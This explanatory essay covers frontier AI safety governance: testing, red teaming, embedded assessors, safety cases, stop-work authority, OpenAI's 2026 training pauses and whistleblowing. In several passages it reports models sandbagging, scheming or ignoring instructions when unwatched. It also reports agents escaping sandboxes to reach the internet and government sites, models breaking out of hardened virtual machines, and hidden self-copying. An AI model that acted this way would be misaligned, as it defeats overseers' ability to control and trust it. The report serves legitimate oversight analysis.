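Weak elicitation, where testers fail to draw out a model's full abilities, can produce a misleadingly low score that the company uses to justify weaker safeguards. The company releases the model believing it is below a danger threshold, and then some users find a better way to draw out its abilities than the testers did. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, argues that no tester can draw out a model's abilities as fully as the internet will after release, so companies should set their thresholds with a margin. This seems right, although nobody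 knows how large the margin should be.

Some models also recognise tests. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) describes two models that give identical answers in a set of tests, so a tester who sees only the answers can't tell them apart. One generally follows its developer's instructions, while the other disregards them if it infers that the evaluator isn't paying attention. Deliberate underperformance in a test is called sandbagging. OpenAI reports that outside testers identified cases of sandbagging or scheming when it let them read the model's chain of thought, the working the model writes out before answering.

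The most demanding form of elicitation is to train the model for the dangerous task. OpenAI did this for biology and cybersecurity before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models, since anybody who downloads the weights can do the same. It didn't do so for GPT-5.5 because, it explained in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, it keeps those weights private and considers a helpful-only version an appropriate test of misuse. That is reasonable as long as nobody steals the weights. No company in the survey reported training its current model for dangerous tasks in three or more high-risk areas.

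### Attacking the model and its safeguards

Red teamers look for any way to make a model fail. They might disguise a forbidden request as a chemistry lesson, or hide instructions in an email that the model will read while sorting someone's inbox. Red teaming is good at finding failures that nobody thought to write a test for.

Testing before release can't show that no failures remain. If a thousand independent jailbreak attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. At that rate, about 3,000 of a million similar attempts after release would succeed. Real attackers also learn from each other, so their attempts may be better than the ones in the test.

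Tests of safeguards measure how often a particular barrier works. The barrier might be a filter that blocks questions about nerve agents or a second model that monitors conversations. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the research groups Gray Swan and FAR.AI searched for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that unlock many kinds of forbidden answers. A company that tests only its finished product may learn that an attack failed but not which barrier stopped it, so it won't know what would happen if that barrier stopped working.

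Some harmful conversations contain no forbidden request. A distressed user may talk to a chatbot for hours while its answers gradually get worse, and a test with one question and one answer will miss this. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it now tests with simulated users that adapt to the model's replies. It introduced these tests for mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance with GPT-5.3 Instant, and runs them before launches.

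### Who tests from outside

Outside testers bring different methods and have less reason to hope that the model passes. The Future of Life Institute sent its survey to nine companies in April 2026, and five described the testing done before the release of their most capable public model. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't reply. The institute couldn't verify the answers.

| Company | Outside testers it named | Deepest access it gave | Who could publish the findings |
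|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US and UK government institutes, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, Gray Swan, FAR.AI | Helpful-only model, plus its chain of thought where testers needed it | Some testers, after OpenAI's review; OpenAI decided what went in its own report |
| Google DeepMind | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Model with the relevant filters switched off | Google DeepMind, in its own summary |
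| Meta | Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio, Scale AI and four others | Helpful-only model | No answer |
| Anthropic | UK government institute | No answer | Testers, after Anthropic's review; Anthropic also wrote its own summary |
| Z.ai | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Apollo Research specialises in testing whether models deceive their developers, SecureBio in biological risks and Irregular in cybersecurity. Anthropic also referred the institute to its published model reports for more about its outside testing, so the single entry for Anthropic may understate how much of this testing it uses.

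No company reported giving a tester more than three weeks of continuous access. OpenAI and one other company said their longest period was more than two weeks but not more than three. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta let outside testers send more requests than ordinary customers could, but still capped the number. A tester who needs thousands of attempts to elicit a rare ability could use up much of the available time and requests on that ability alone.

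A company can also change a model after a tester has spent two weeks on it. Google DeepMind said that it made "very minor" training changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety tests, and that the model's summary report didn't mention them. Anthropic, Meta and Z.ai said they released the version they had tested. Minor changes may well be harmless, but outsiders can't check that if they don't know about the changes.

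Publication terms give developers a lot of control over what outside testers can publish. OpenAI's sample contracts class the outputs of unreleased models as confidential and require written approval before a tester publishes research from the work. Once a model is released, testers can rerun their tests on the public version and publish those results freely. Companies sometimes approve awkward findings. METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, published a report on OpenAI's GPT-5 and stated that the company's review hadn't changed its conclusions or tone. But no company in the survey had promised to reprint an outsider's report unredacted, although the questionnaire offered that option.

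Money may also influence testers. OpenAI listed only METR and the two government institutes as having no financial ties to it. The company offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the results. Google DeepMind also pays, with the same condition. Paying for months of skilled work is fair, but a tester who hopes for another contract may still soften a report without being asked.

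### What governments test

The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) received early versions of GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI's answers to the Future of Life Institute, they tested its abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, along with its safeguards. AISI also tested cybersecurity for Anthropic.

Along with the model, OpenAI gave AISI access to prototype safeguards, the design of the monitoring system, the unpublished policy on biological content, and the chains of thought of the models that do the monitoring. An attacker wouldn't normally have any of this, but a tester who knows how a monitor reaches its decisions can spend the two weeks testing its likely blind spots instead of guessing where they are.

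Unlike companies, government testers can draw on classified knowledge of weapons. But the public learns less from their tests. OpenAI said that some government findings remain internal because the institutes prefer not to publish them in full. A buyer such as a hospital may therefore know that CAISI tested a model but not how the model performed.

### Bug bounties and gradual release

A bug bounty pays outsiders to report flaws. It brings in far more people than a company could hire, and it keeps running after release. OpenAI runs one for security flaws, and Meta's bounties also cover catastrophic risks. But bounty hunters look for faults they can demonstrate and get paid for. They are unlikely to spend a year showing that a diagnostic tool works slightly worse for older women, even though this could harm more patients than a software flaw.

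Gradual release limits the damage from problems that earlier tests missed. The hospital company could first run its software silently, so that radiologists keep working in the old order while engineers compare the two lists. It could then switch on the new list at one hospital before selling it to others. This catches problems that depend on real staff and equipment, but rare failures can take a long time to appear. If the software makes a fatal mistake once in 100,000 scans, a hospital that does 200 scans a day will encounter one about every 500 days.

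Frontier developers often have their own staff test a system first. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI gave a limited number of employees a model that could work on its own for long periods, and they saw new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests based on those failures. This staged approach allowed OpenAI to find the problem before the public had the model.

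A model can cause harm while only the company's staff are using it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) warns that a model might secretly run copies of itself inside the company or tamper with the training of its successor. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, OpenAI said outside testers finished only after it had deployed the model broadly to staff. One other company said its outside tests came before internal deployment. Another had formal safety rules for internal use that were less strict than its rules for public release.

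OpenAI described a monitor for its standard internal coding agents. A powerful model reads the full record of what the agents do, including their reasoning, and raises an alert if they break security rules or depart from what the user wanted. This is useful, but it catches bad behaviour only after an agent has started work.

### From test results to a safety case

Test results show that a product is safe only if someone explains why those tests and scores justify the intended use. A safety case provides that explanation. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, as *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* describes.

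For the hospital software, the main claim might be that no patient waits more than an hour because the software ranked their scan too low. The argument is that the one-hour rule overrides the ranking. The evidence is a test in which engineers deliberately gave urgent scans the lowest rank and timed the waits. A critic can then ask about a weak step, which is much more useful than asking whether the product is "safe". For example, she might ask what happens if the server restarts and loses track of the waiting times.

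Wasil and colleagues want developers of high-risk AI to bear the burden of proof, as nuclear companies do. American nuclear reactor designers must show that they expect serious core damage less than once in 10,000 years. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a regulator might, for example, require the risk from AI-enabled biological weapons to stay below 1 in 100,000. Nobody can yet calculate such a number, so their list of evidence is more useful. It includes what a model does in tests, what researchers can learn from its internal workings, how the developer trained it, and the company's security, safety culture and emergency plans.

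OpenAI published early guidelines for safety cases on 28 September 2026. The company argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misalignment incidents, in which a model does something its developer didn't intend. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so the documents it proposes aren't yet as rigorous as an aircraft's safety case.

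The timing is the most important part of the proposal. A company normally writes its safety report for a release, when training has finished and the sales team is waiting. If engineers had to complete a document before training could continue, they could stop a problem much earlier. But staff could also end up copying the document from one run to the next, particularly if nobody outside the project reads it.

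Since November, OpenAI has required a model to pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before public release. The first review matters because OpenAI said in its survey answer that outside testing had come too late for the move to staff use.

### Assessors inside the company

Embedded assessors get more access than outsiders who are only lent a model. They work inside the developer, where they can examine training records, monitoring systems and internal tests, and ask staff to explain the records. In September 2026, after Anthropic had promised such a programme, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November.

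Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the people and systems that control them. They will examine whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR chooses its own priorities within that run and can sample intermediate versions of the model.

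Goodfire studies the internal workings of models and will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work. The work could make models safer, but it gives outsiders less independent evidence than a public audit would.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has published unusually full terms for its review of OpenAI's own tests. For six weeks from early December, its staff will check how well those tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. They can use a handful of models, including at least one otherwise available only to OpenAI's staff, and see raw chains of thought, selected internal tests and safety case documents. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve each person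 who takes part.

If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or directly to the committee. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* adds that the committee will receive the full report, while OpenAI can ask for redactions in the public one. Transluce may not publish any results about models that remain internal. This is a serious restriction, since internal models are a large part of the reason for putting assessors inside the company.

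Apollo Research has similar terms, with some protections. Mowshowitz quotes its announcement that OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. Transluce will likewise list the access it requested and which requests OpenAI declined.

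Transluce says its access is not "employee-level". If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale complained that the assessors had narrow remits, that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

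The critics are right that OpenAI has fallen short of Altman's pledge. An employee who needed permission to talk to colleagues wouldn't get much done, and a worried engineer may not contact an assessor if management has to know. Still, METR can examine a training run that an ordinary outside tester would never see. Mowshowitz similarly welcomes the programme but criticises OpenAI for not fully keeping the pledge.

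### What METR found at Anthropic

Outside review can also reveal how a company works. In November 2026, METR published a report on Anthropic's use of AI to significantly speed up the development of its models. A tester with two weeks' access to a finished model could hardly have discovered this, because testing whether a model can write code doesn't reveal how much faster the whole company works with it. According to NPR, the report raised concern about how close leading companies are to using AI to build more powerful AI autonomously.

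### Secrecy, cost and delay

Longer testing would help most with problems that appear slowly or depend on how a company works. Apollo Research argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests also can't show whether a company monitors all its models or how it responds when a monitor raises an alarm. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, recommends continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least once a quarter.

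Developers have good reasons for some secrecy. Training records could help a rival, and a description of an unfixed flaw could help an attacker. Each assessor is also another insider who might leak something. But these risks justify controlling publication and vetting assessors much more than they justify keeping assessors away from the evidence. GovAI argues that embedding assessors can improve security, presumably because the files and models can stay on the developer's premises.

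Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. This delay makes sense for a security flaw, since publishing it too early could put people in danger. There is less reason to wait when an assessor finds that a company has misjudged a risk, because a correction to a risk report doesn't give an attacker a way in, and regulators may need it quickly.

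Testing is a burden mostly because few people can do it. METR declined to test GPT-5.5 directly, citing limited capacity and a broader project with OpenAI. For gpt-oss, OpenAI asked outsiders to review its worst-case training experiments rather than repeat them, because few organisations outside the major developers have the necessary equipment and expertise. The reviewers' suggestions changed the final experiments, so a review can be a useful substitute. If a law required months of full testing for every model, there would soon be too few testers, and OpenAI wants governments to build public institutions that can test models before release.

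Delay is a more serious objection. A four-month test before every release would be expensive for a company if its competitors didn't have to wait, and would keep useful products from hospitals and other customers. Continuous assessment avoids much of this wait because the assessors work while the model is still in training. By the time the company wants to release it, the assessors already know where to look. They may still find a fault that takes months to fix, but the testing itself doesn't cause that delay.

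Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that even assessments with more access may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions about development. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for instance, the company's leaders can reject the recommendations of its internal safety group, subject to oversight by the board's safety committee.

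## Who in the leadership answers for safety and can stop work?

At every company, somebody has to make the final decision about safety. That person is accountable only if the company has named them as the owner of the risk, they can halt the work, warnings reach them in time, someone independent checks their decisions, and they face consequences for failure.

Suppose forty hospitals use a company's software to sort scans, and the daily count of urgent scans drops at six of them. If the company has made its head of product responsible for missed scans, the engineers know whom to call. She also needs the authority to switch the software off without the sales director's agreement, and she needs to receive alarms immediately rather than in an inbox she checks only on Mondays. Her bonus may depend on a smooth launch, so someone outside her team should check afterwards whether she waited too long.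 If she ignores three alarms and keeps the bonus, her colleagues will conclude that alarms can be ignored. A just culture would still protect her if she had investigated an alarm and misjudged it in good faith.

In some critical domains, the law requires companies to name a responsible person. British banks must tell regulators which senior manager is responsible for each part of the business, and the regulators can fine that manager. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a manufacturer must have a person responsible for regulatory compliance and may not penalise them for doing the job properly. California's frontier AI law only requires large developers to describe their internal governance.

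### The three lines model

Many companies divide these duties using the three lines model, promoted by the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body. The first line is the people who manage the risk as part of their job, such as the engineers who update the scan software. The second line is specialists, such as a safety manager or a security team, who set limits and check whether the engineers keep to them. The third line is internal audit, which reports to the board rather than to the managers it examines. Auditors might pull the records of the last ten alarms to see how many led to a shutdown.

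The "three lines of defence" model has a poor record in banking. Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in 2013 that it had given banks a misplaced sense of security, partly because staff in risk, compliance and audit lacked the status to challenge the people making the money. An AI company could easily repeat this, since a researcher whom rivals want to hire will usually have more status than the person reviewing her training run.

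The EU code of practice similarly asks developers to assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking that all of it is adequate.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's research and product teams manage the risk. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, approves the threat models and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then accepts or rejects the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with state attorneys general that the committee could halt a release even if the company's own thresholds would allow it.

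Part-time directors can use these substantial powers only if they hear about a problem, and most of what they hear comes from the executives they oversee. The embedded assessors give them another source of information, because the committee will receive Transluce's full report.

OpenAI's governance framework also assigns legal responsibility for compliance to two of its companies, OpenAI OpCo LLC in California and OpenAI Ireland Limited in the EU, where the Irish company's directors oversee systemic risk. Naming a company shows a regulator whom to pursue, but doesn't identify a person to call in an emergency. The framework lists the people who may propose changes to it, including the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chief information security officer and the general counsel, and the legal department runs the process. OpenAI promises to present important changes to the committee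 and the Irish board "for oversight", but doesn't promise to wait for their approval.

An equivalent of internal audit is harder to find. OpenAI has outside firms audit its information security. These audits are useful, but the board can't learn from them whether executives were right to continue a risky training run.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of its safety framework. Under the May 2025 version, staff tested a model and wrote a report on what it could do. The chief executive and the officer then decided together whether the model had reached a threshold and whether Anthropic could release it. The board approved changes to the framework after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest.

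In 2024 Anthropic made Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, its Responsible Scaling Officer. A founder has enough standing to enforce a halt to work, which a middle manager might not. But he also has a large financial interest in the company, so somebody else needs to check his decisions.

The trust is supposed to help with this. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), which describes the company's October filing to go public, the trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. Through a holding company they own, the seven founders hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and can do so without losing that vote. Their control ends once the holding company has had fewer than three founders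 in it for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date but can be amended.

This arrangement protects cautious decisions, because shareholders could not easily sack the founders for delaying a profitable model. It offers much less protection against the founders' own mistakes. The trustees could elect new directors, who could then replace the chief executive, but that would take weeks or months, and a model that has escaped from a test environment might do its damage within hours.

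### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 left the approval of safety plans to internal bodies, such as DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. The framework did not specify which of them an engineer should approach to stop a release. Google has signed the EU code, so it should have settled this privately, even if outsiders can't see the answer.

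| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | The board; its safety committee can also halt a release |
| Anthropic (2025 policy) | Staff who test the model | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, a majority of which the trust elects |
| Google DeepMind (2025 framework) | Safety staff | One or more internal councils | Unclear |

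### Should leaders be able to overrule their safety advisers?

In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a B for governance and accountability, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C-. None of the other six companies scored above D+. The grades also cover whistleblowing, so they don't measure only who can stop work. The reviewers asked OpenAI to remove its leaders' ability to override the Safety Advisory Group. They found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of executives, and asked the company for clear decision-making authority, an executive risk officer and an independent audit.

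Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* included a reply from Mistral, but none from OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Mistral objected that the index penalises developers who publish their weights, and that it is risky for a few companies to decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone. The worry about concentrated power is fair, but nobody can recall published weights, so it matters even more who at Mistral can stop a release. Axios also notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Readers might discount the grades for that reason, but OpenAI's own documents confirm the override.

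If leaders couldn't overrule the advisers, someone would have to hold the advisers accountable for the final decision, and the advisers might become as cautious about upsetting colleagues as executives are about upsetting investors. It would probably be better to let leaders overrule the advisers only in writing, with their reasons sent to the board's safety committee before work continues, so that the committee can intervene in time.

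### The retreat from pledges to pause

A company that pledges to pause makes a hard decision before it has a launch date to protect. The Future of Life Institute found that by mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. Anthropic softened its promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). That month, Kaplan told TIME that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped training while its competitors raced ahead.

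A serious argument behind this is that if the most careful company stops for six months and its rivals don't, less careful companies will build the most powerful models. The careful company will also have less money for safety research and less influence over the rules.

The argument is strongest when the danger comes from customers, who can switch to another company's model, and much weaker when the danger is a model breaking out of its developer's own computers. OpenAI could have prevented the Hugging Face attack by stopping the tests that led to it, whatever Google or Anthropic were doing.

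In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of a joint pause in AI development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support one. But the Future of Life Institute notes that each call depended on developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms that others could verify. Nobody offered to stop first or defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would judge.

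OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, published on 30 November 2026, is a later attempt at shared rules. It proposes limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. The limits could rise as confidence in safety grows. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary on ai-today.org, developers would have to show at each threshold that their safeguards were adequate. The first check would assess how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI has not fixed the threshold or defined what counts as a pass, so the proposal can't yet stop any work.

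Governments could solve the problem of who stops first by making everyone stop. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that President Trump agreed in September to share information on AI dangers with China, but told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

### OpenAI's August pause

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. On 7 August, the company concluded that it couldn't rule out critical cyberattack abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It paused internal activities that fell short of stricter security rules and slowed Astra's development, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

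On 18 August, OpenAI gave a fuller account in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. A "significant number" of other Astra jobs also remained paused until engineers could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment research.

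During the pause, OpenAI carried on with smaller training runs and tests, other research and customer products, Forlini (2026) reported for Fortune in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. Altman said the company still expected to release new models soon and that the pause affected later ones, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The company had paused the riskiest part of development, and customers may hardly have noticed.

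A stricter rule in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required the company to "halt further development" if a model reached the Critical threshold, until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI first responded by slowing Astra down. By 18 August it had defined stronger security requirements and allowed some Astra training that met them. It formally classed Astra as Critical only on 1 September.

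Under its governance framework, OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. By that standard, the rule would have taken effect on 7 August, though OpenAI could argue that it wrote the safeguards before then. A pledge to halt work should state whether suspicion is enough to trigger it, because there will always be a period when a company suspects but doesn't know. OpenAI was also applying its strictest rule for the first time while rewriting the framework and deciding what should replace that rule.

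In its account of the pause, OpenAI doesn't say who ordered it. The Safety Advisory Group may have recommended it and the leadership agreed, or the chief executive may have acted first. The difference matters to directors and regulators because a structure that works only when the chief executive is already worried is a weak safeguard.

### What the pause cost

OpenAI said its security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. Experts told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate the Hugging Face attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That is trivial for a company that has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to infrastructure, and the lost time was probably worth far more.

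Monitoring is the ongoing expense. OpenAI estimates that it uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity being monitored, and told The Register that it wouldn't pass the cost on to customers. The company hasn't disclosed how much of its computing it monitors. If it monitored half, monitoring would add about 10% to its total computing. Even that is a real sacrifice for a company that doesn't expect to make a profit before 2030, and such spending is better evidence of its priorities than speeches about safety.

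The monitoring also came with a useful form of stop-work authority, the recognised power to halt a test, training run or release on safety grounds. When the system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The safety team therefore doesn't have to convince the researchers that the alarm is real before work stops.

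### The September pause

OpenAI soon needed that authority. On 20 September, an agent in a training run was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot on the live internet. OpenAI stopped the run. It later paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the company's statement in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

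OpenAI dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October, but Condon reported for the Associated Press that the wider halt came on 25 September, hours after the company disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. If so, only the affected run stopped at first, and the full pause lasted about six days. The delay matters because every other run presumably relied on similar filters. OpenAI said its safety case had depended on the model being unable to reach the live internet, an assumption that failed on the 20th.

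The September pause applied only to OpenAI's most capable models, but it was broader than the August one because it also covered testing and most practical use of those models inside the company. OpenAI decided that it would restart only after confirming that it had closed the gap and then attacking the system again to look for others. It later acknowledged that the pause had hurt it competitively but did not publish a figure.

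A clear condition for restarting is much better than a fixed number of days, because engineers can't meet it just by waiting. But OpenAI judged for itself whether it had met the condition. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, 22 days after the pause ended, describes how the company moved training into a new offline environment and had its strongest models attack the boundaries. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and pass messages between tasks that should have been isolated. These findings suggest that the extra testing was necessary, but outsiders saw them too late to question the restart.

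Authority to stop a model only helps if the off switch works. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the company's kill switch failed in the September incident. OpenAI now has a central system that connects every research job that runs a model. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and output also stops if the system itself goes down.

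Deciding to shut down a model will usually take longer than the shutdown itself. Under the August targets, the monitoring system could take 30 minutes to raise an alert, and staff could take another 30 to assess it. A model could therefore run for about an hour after the first suspicious sign before the 35-second shutdown begins. That delay may be acceptable for a slow mistake, but a fast attack could be over by then.

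### Why Anthropic did not pause

On 14 August, four days before OpenAI announced its first pause, Anthropic said that a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary as long as it followed the safeguards in the 186-page risk report it had published. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Anthropic maintains that these safeguards prevent the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, and that its commitment to safety hasn't changed.

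This is a legitimate position. If OpenAI paused because its monitoring had gaps, a company without those gaps would have less reason to stop, and pausing for appearances would waste time that safety researchers could use. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, similarly argued that companies should allow "enough time" to meet a reasonable safety standard rather than set a fixed delay.

But Anthropic's case depends on its own assessment of its safeguards, and there were reasons to doubt that assessment. Its models had also gained unauthorised access to other systems during tests, after staff accidentally connected them to the internet. In November, METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was accelerating the company's work. The executives deciding whether to continue were therefore relying on a report that was too reassuring on at least one important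 point, though that doesn't prove Anthropic should have paused.

The two companies' choices are weak evidence of which has the better culture. OpenAI stopped after serious failures. Another company might carry on because it had prevented such failures, or because it had never looked for them.

### Staff, computing power and money

Outsiders often look at staffing because it is easier to observe than boardroom debates. In March 2026, the columnist Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that the people focused on making generative AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, and that spending on safety roles looks negligible next to the money going into more powerful models.

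Her estimate is rough, and such counts depend heavily on how safety staff are defined. An engineer who secures the training computers may do more to prevent the next escape than a researcher with "safety" in her job title, but a headcount could easily leave him out. A company can also hire many safety staff and ignore them.

Promises of computing power are easier to check in principle, since researchers know whether they received it. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received that share. OpenAI had dissolved the team earlier that month. The computing power OpenAI devoted to monitoring in 2026 is more persuasive than such a promise, provided OpenAI keeps supplying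 it, because the monitoring system must run whenever the most capable models train with tools, so researchers can't quietly postpone it.

Departures are another sign, though an ambiguous one. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had recently lost its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, its head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, and two other senior people with safety backgrounds, Joshua Achiam and Sandhini Agarwal. Axios didn't report why they left. Still, the head of safety systems is one of the few people OpenAI's governance framework names as able to propose changes to it. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety non-profit, thought more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused.

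Investors can push leaders to give safety less weight. Some Anthropic investors wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to talk less about the dangers of AI, Axios reported, citing The Information. Another investor told Axios that the company's warnings were credible and that it was unclear who else in the industry could speak so candidly. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, which will give them many more shareholders with views on delays.

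### What happens to leaders when safety fails?

Accountability is weakest at this last step. A board can dismiss a chief executive or cut his pay, and Microsoft ties part of its executives' pay to security. The penalties in state laws are mostly fines on the company. A million-dollar fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has started to question executives. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received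 similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

Whether or not it finds wrongdoing, an investigation gives companies a practical reason to keep better records, because an executive who has to testify about a safety decision needs to know who made it and what they knew. It is also harder to avoid responsibility by pointing to a committee when an investigator can ask each member what they recommended.

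The FTC's powers over deception are better suited to a company that promises customers a safeguard and doesn't provide it than to one that promises very little. Executives who expect questions about every public commitment may prefer to make vaguer ones. The retreat from pledges to pause began before the investigation, so the FTC didn't cause it, but the investigation could make those pledges harder to restore. Anthropic has warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

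## Can staff raise concerns and be heard?

Leaders can only stop work over a danger they know about, and junior staff often notice it first because they work where faults appear. At the company that sorts hospital scans, a support engineer might take three calls in a week from radiologists who found a scan of a brain bleed near the bottom of the list. Her manager reads a monthly total of support calls, and the directors see a slide about customer satisfaction. Each summary leaves out detail, and the people who write these summaries usually hope to report good news.

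After OpenAI fired them in autumn 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that safety researchers at frontier developers "see risks before anyone else". The California Senate Judiciary Committee, analysing an early version of SB 53, argued that people who work on AI models need stronger protection because the models are complex and opaque and no regulator fully oversees their development.

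### What a working channel needs

Most concerns should go to a manager, who can often fix the problem the same day. The support engineer needs another way to raise a concern if her manager dismisses it, or if he himself told customers that the software never misses a bleed.

An employee who raises a concern may want to stay anonymous. A web form that hides her name helps, but in a team of four the details of her complaint may still identify her. The investigator will have questions, so a good system lets them exchange messages without revealing who she is. She needs protection from dismissal and from subtler retaliation, such as a poor review or being left out of meetings. As in a just culture, she should be protected even if her concern was honest but mistaken.

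An employee's report should go to someone outside her chain of command, such as a member of a board committee, who has enough authority and technical knowledge to investigate. That person should then tell her what happened. If she hears nothing for three months, she can't tell whether her report is being carefully investigated or was deleted, and her colleagues will conclude that reporting is pointless. Feedback also lets her correct mistakes, such as an investigator checking the wrong hospital. If the company still won't act, she must be able to go to a regulator without losing her job.

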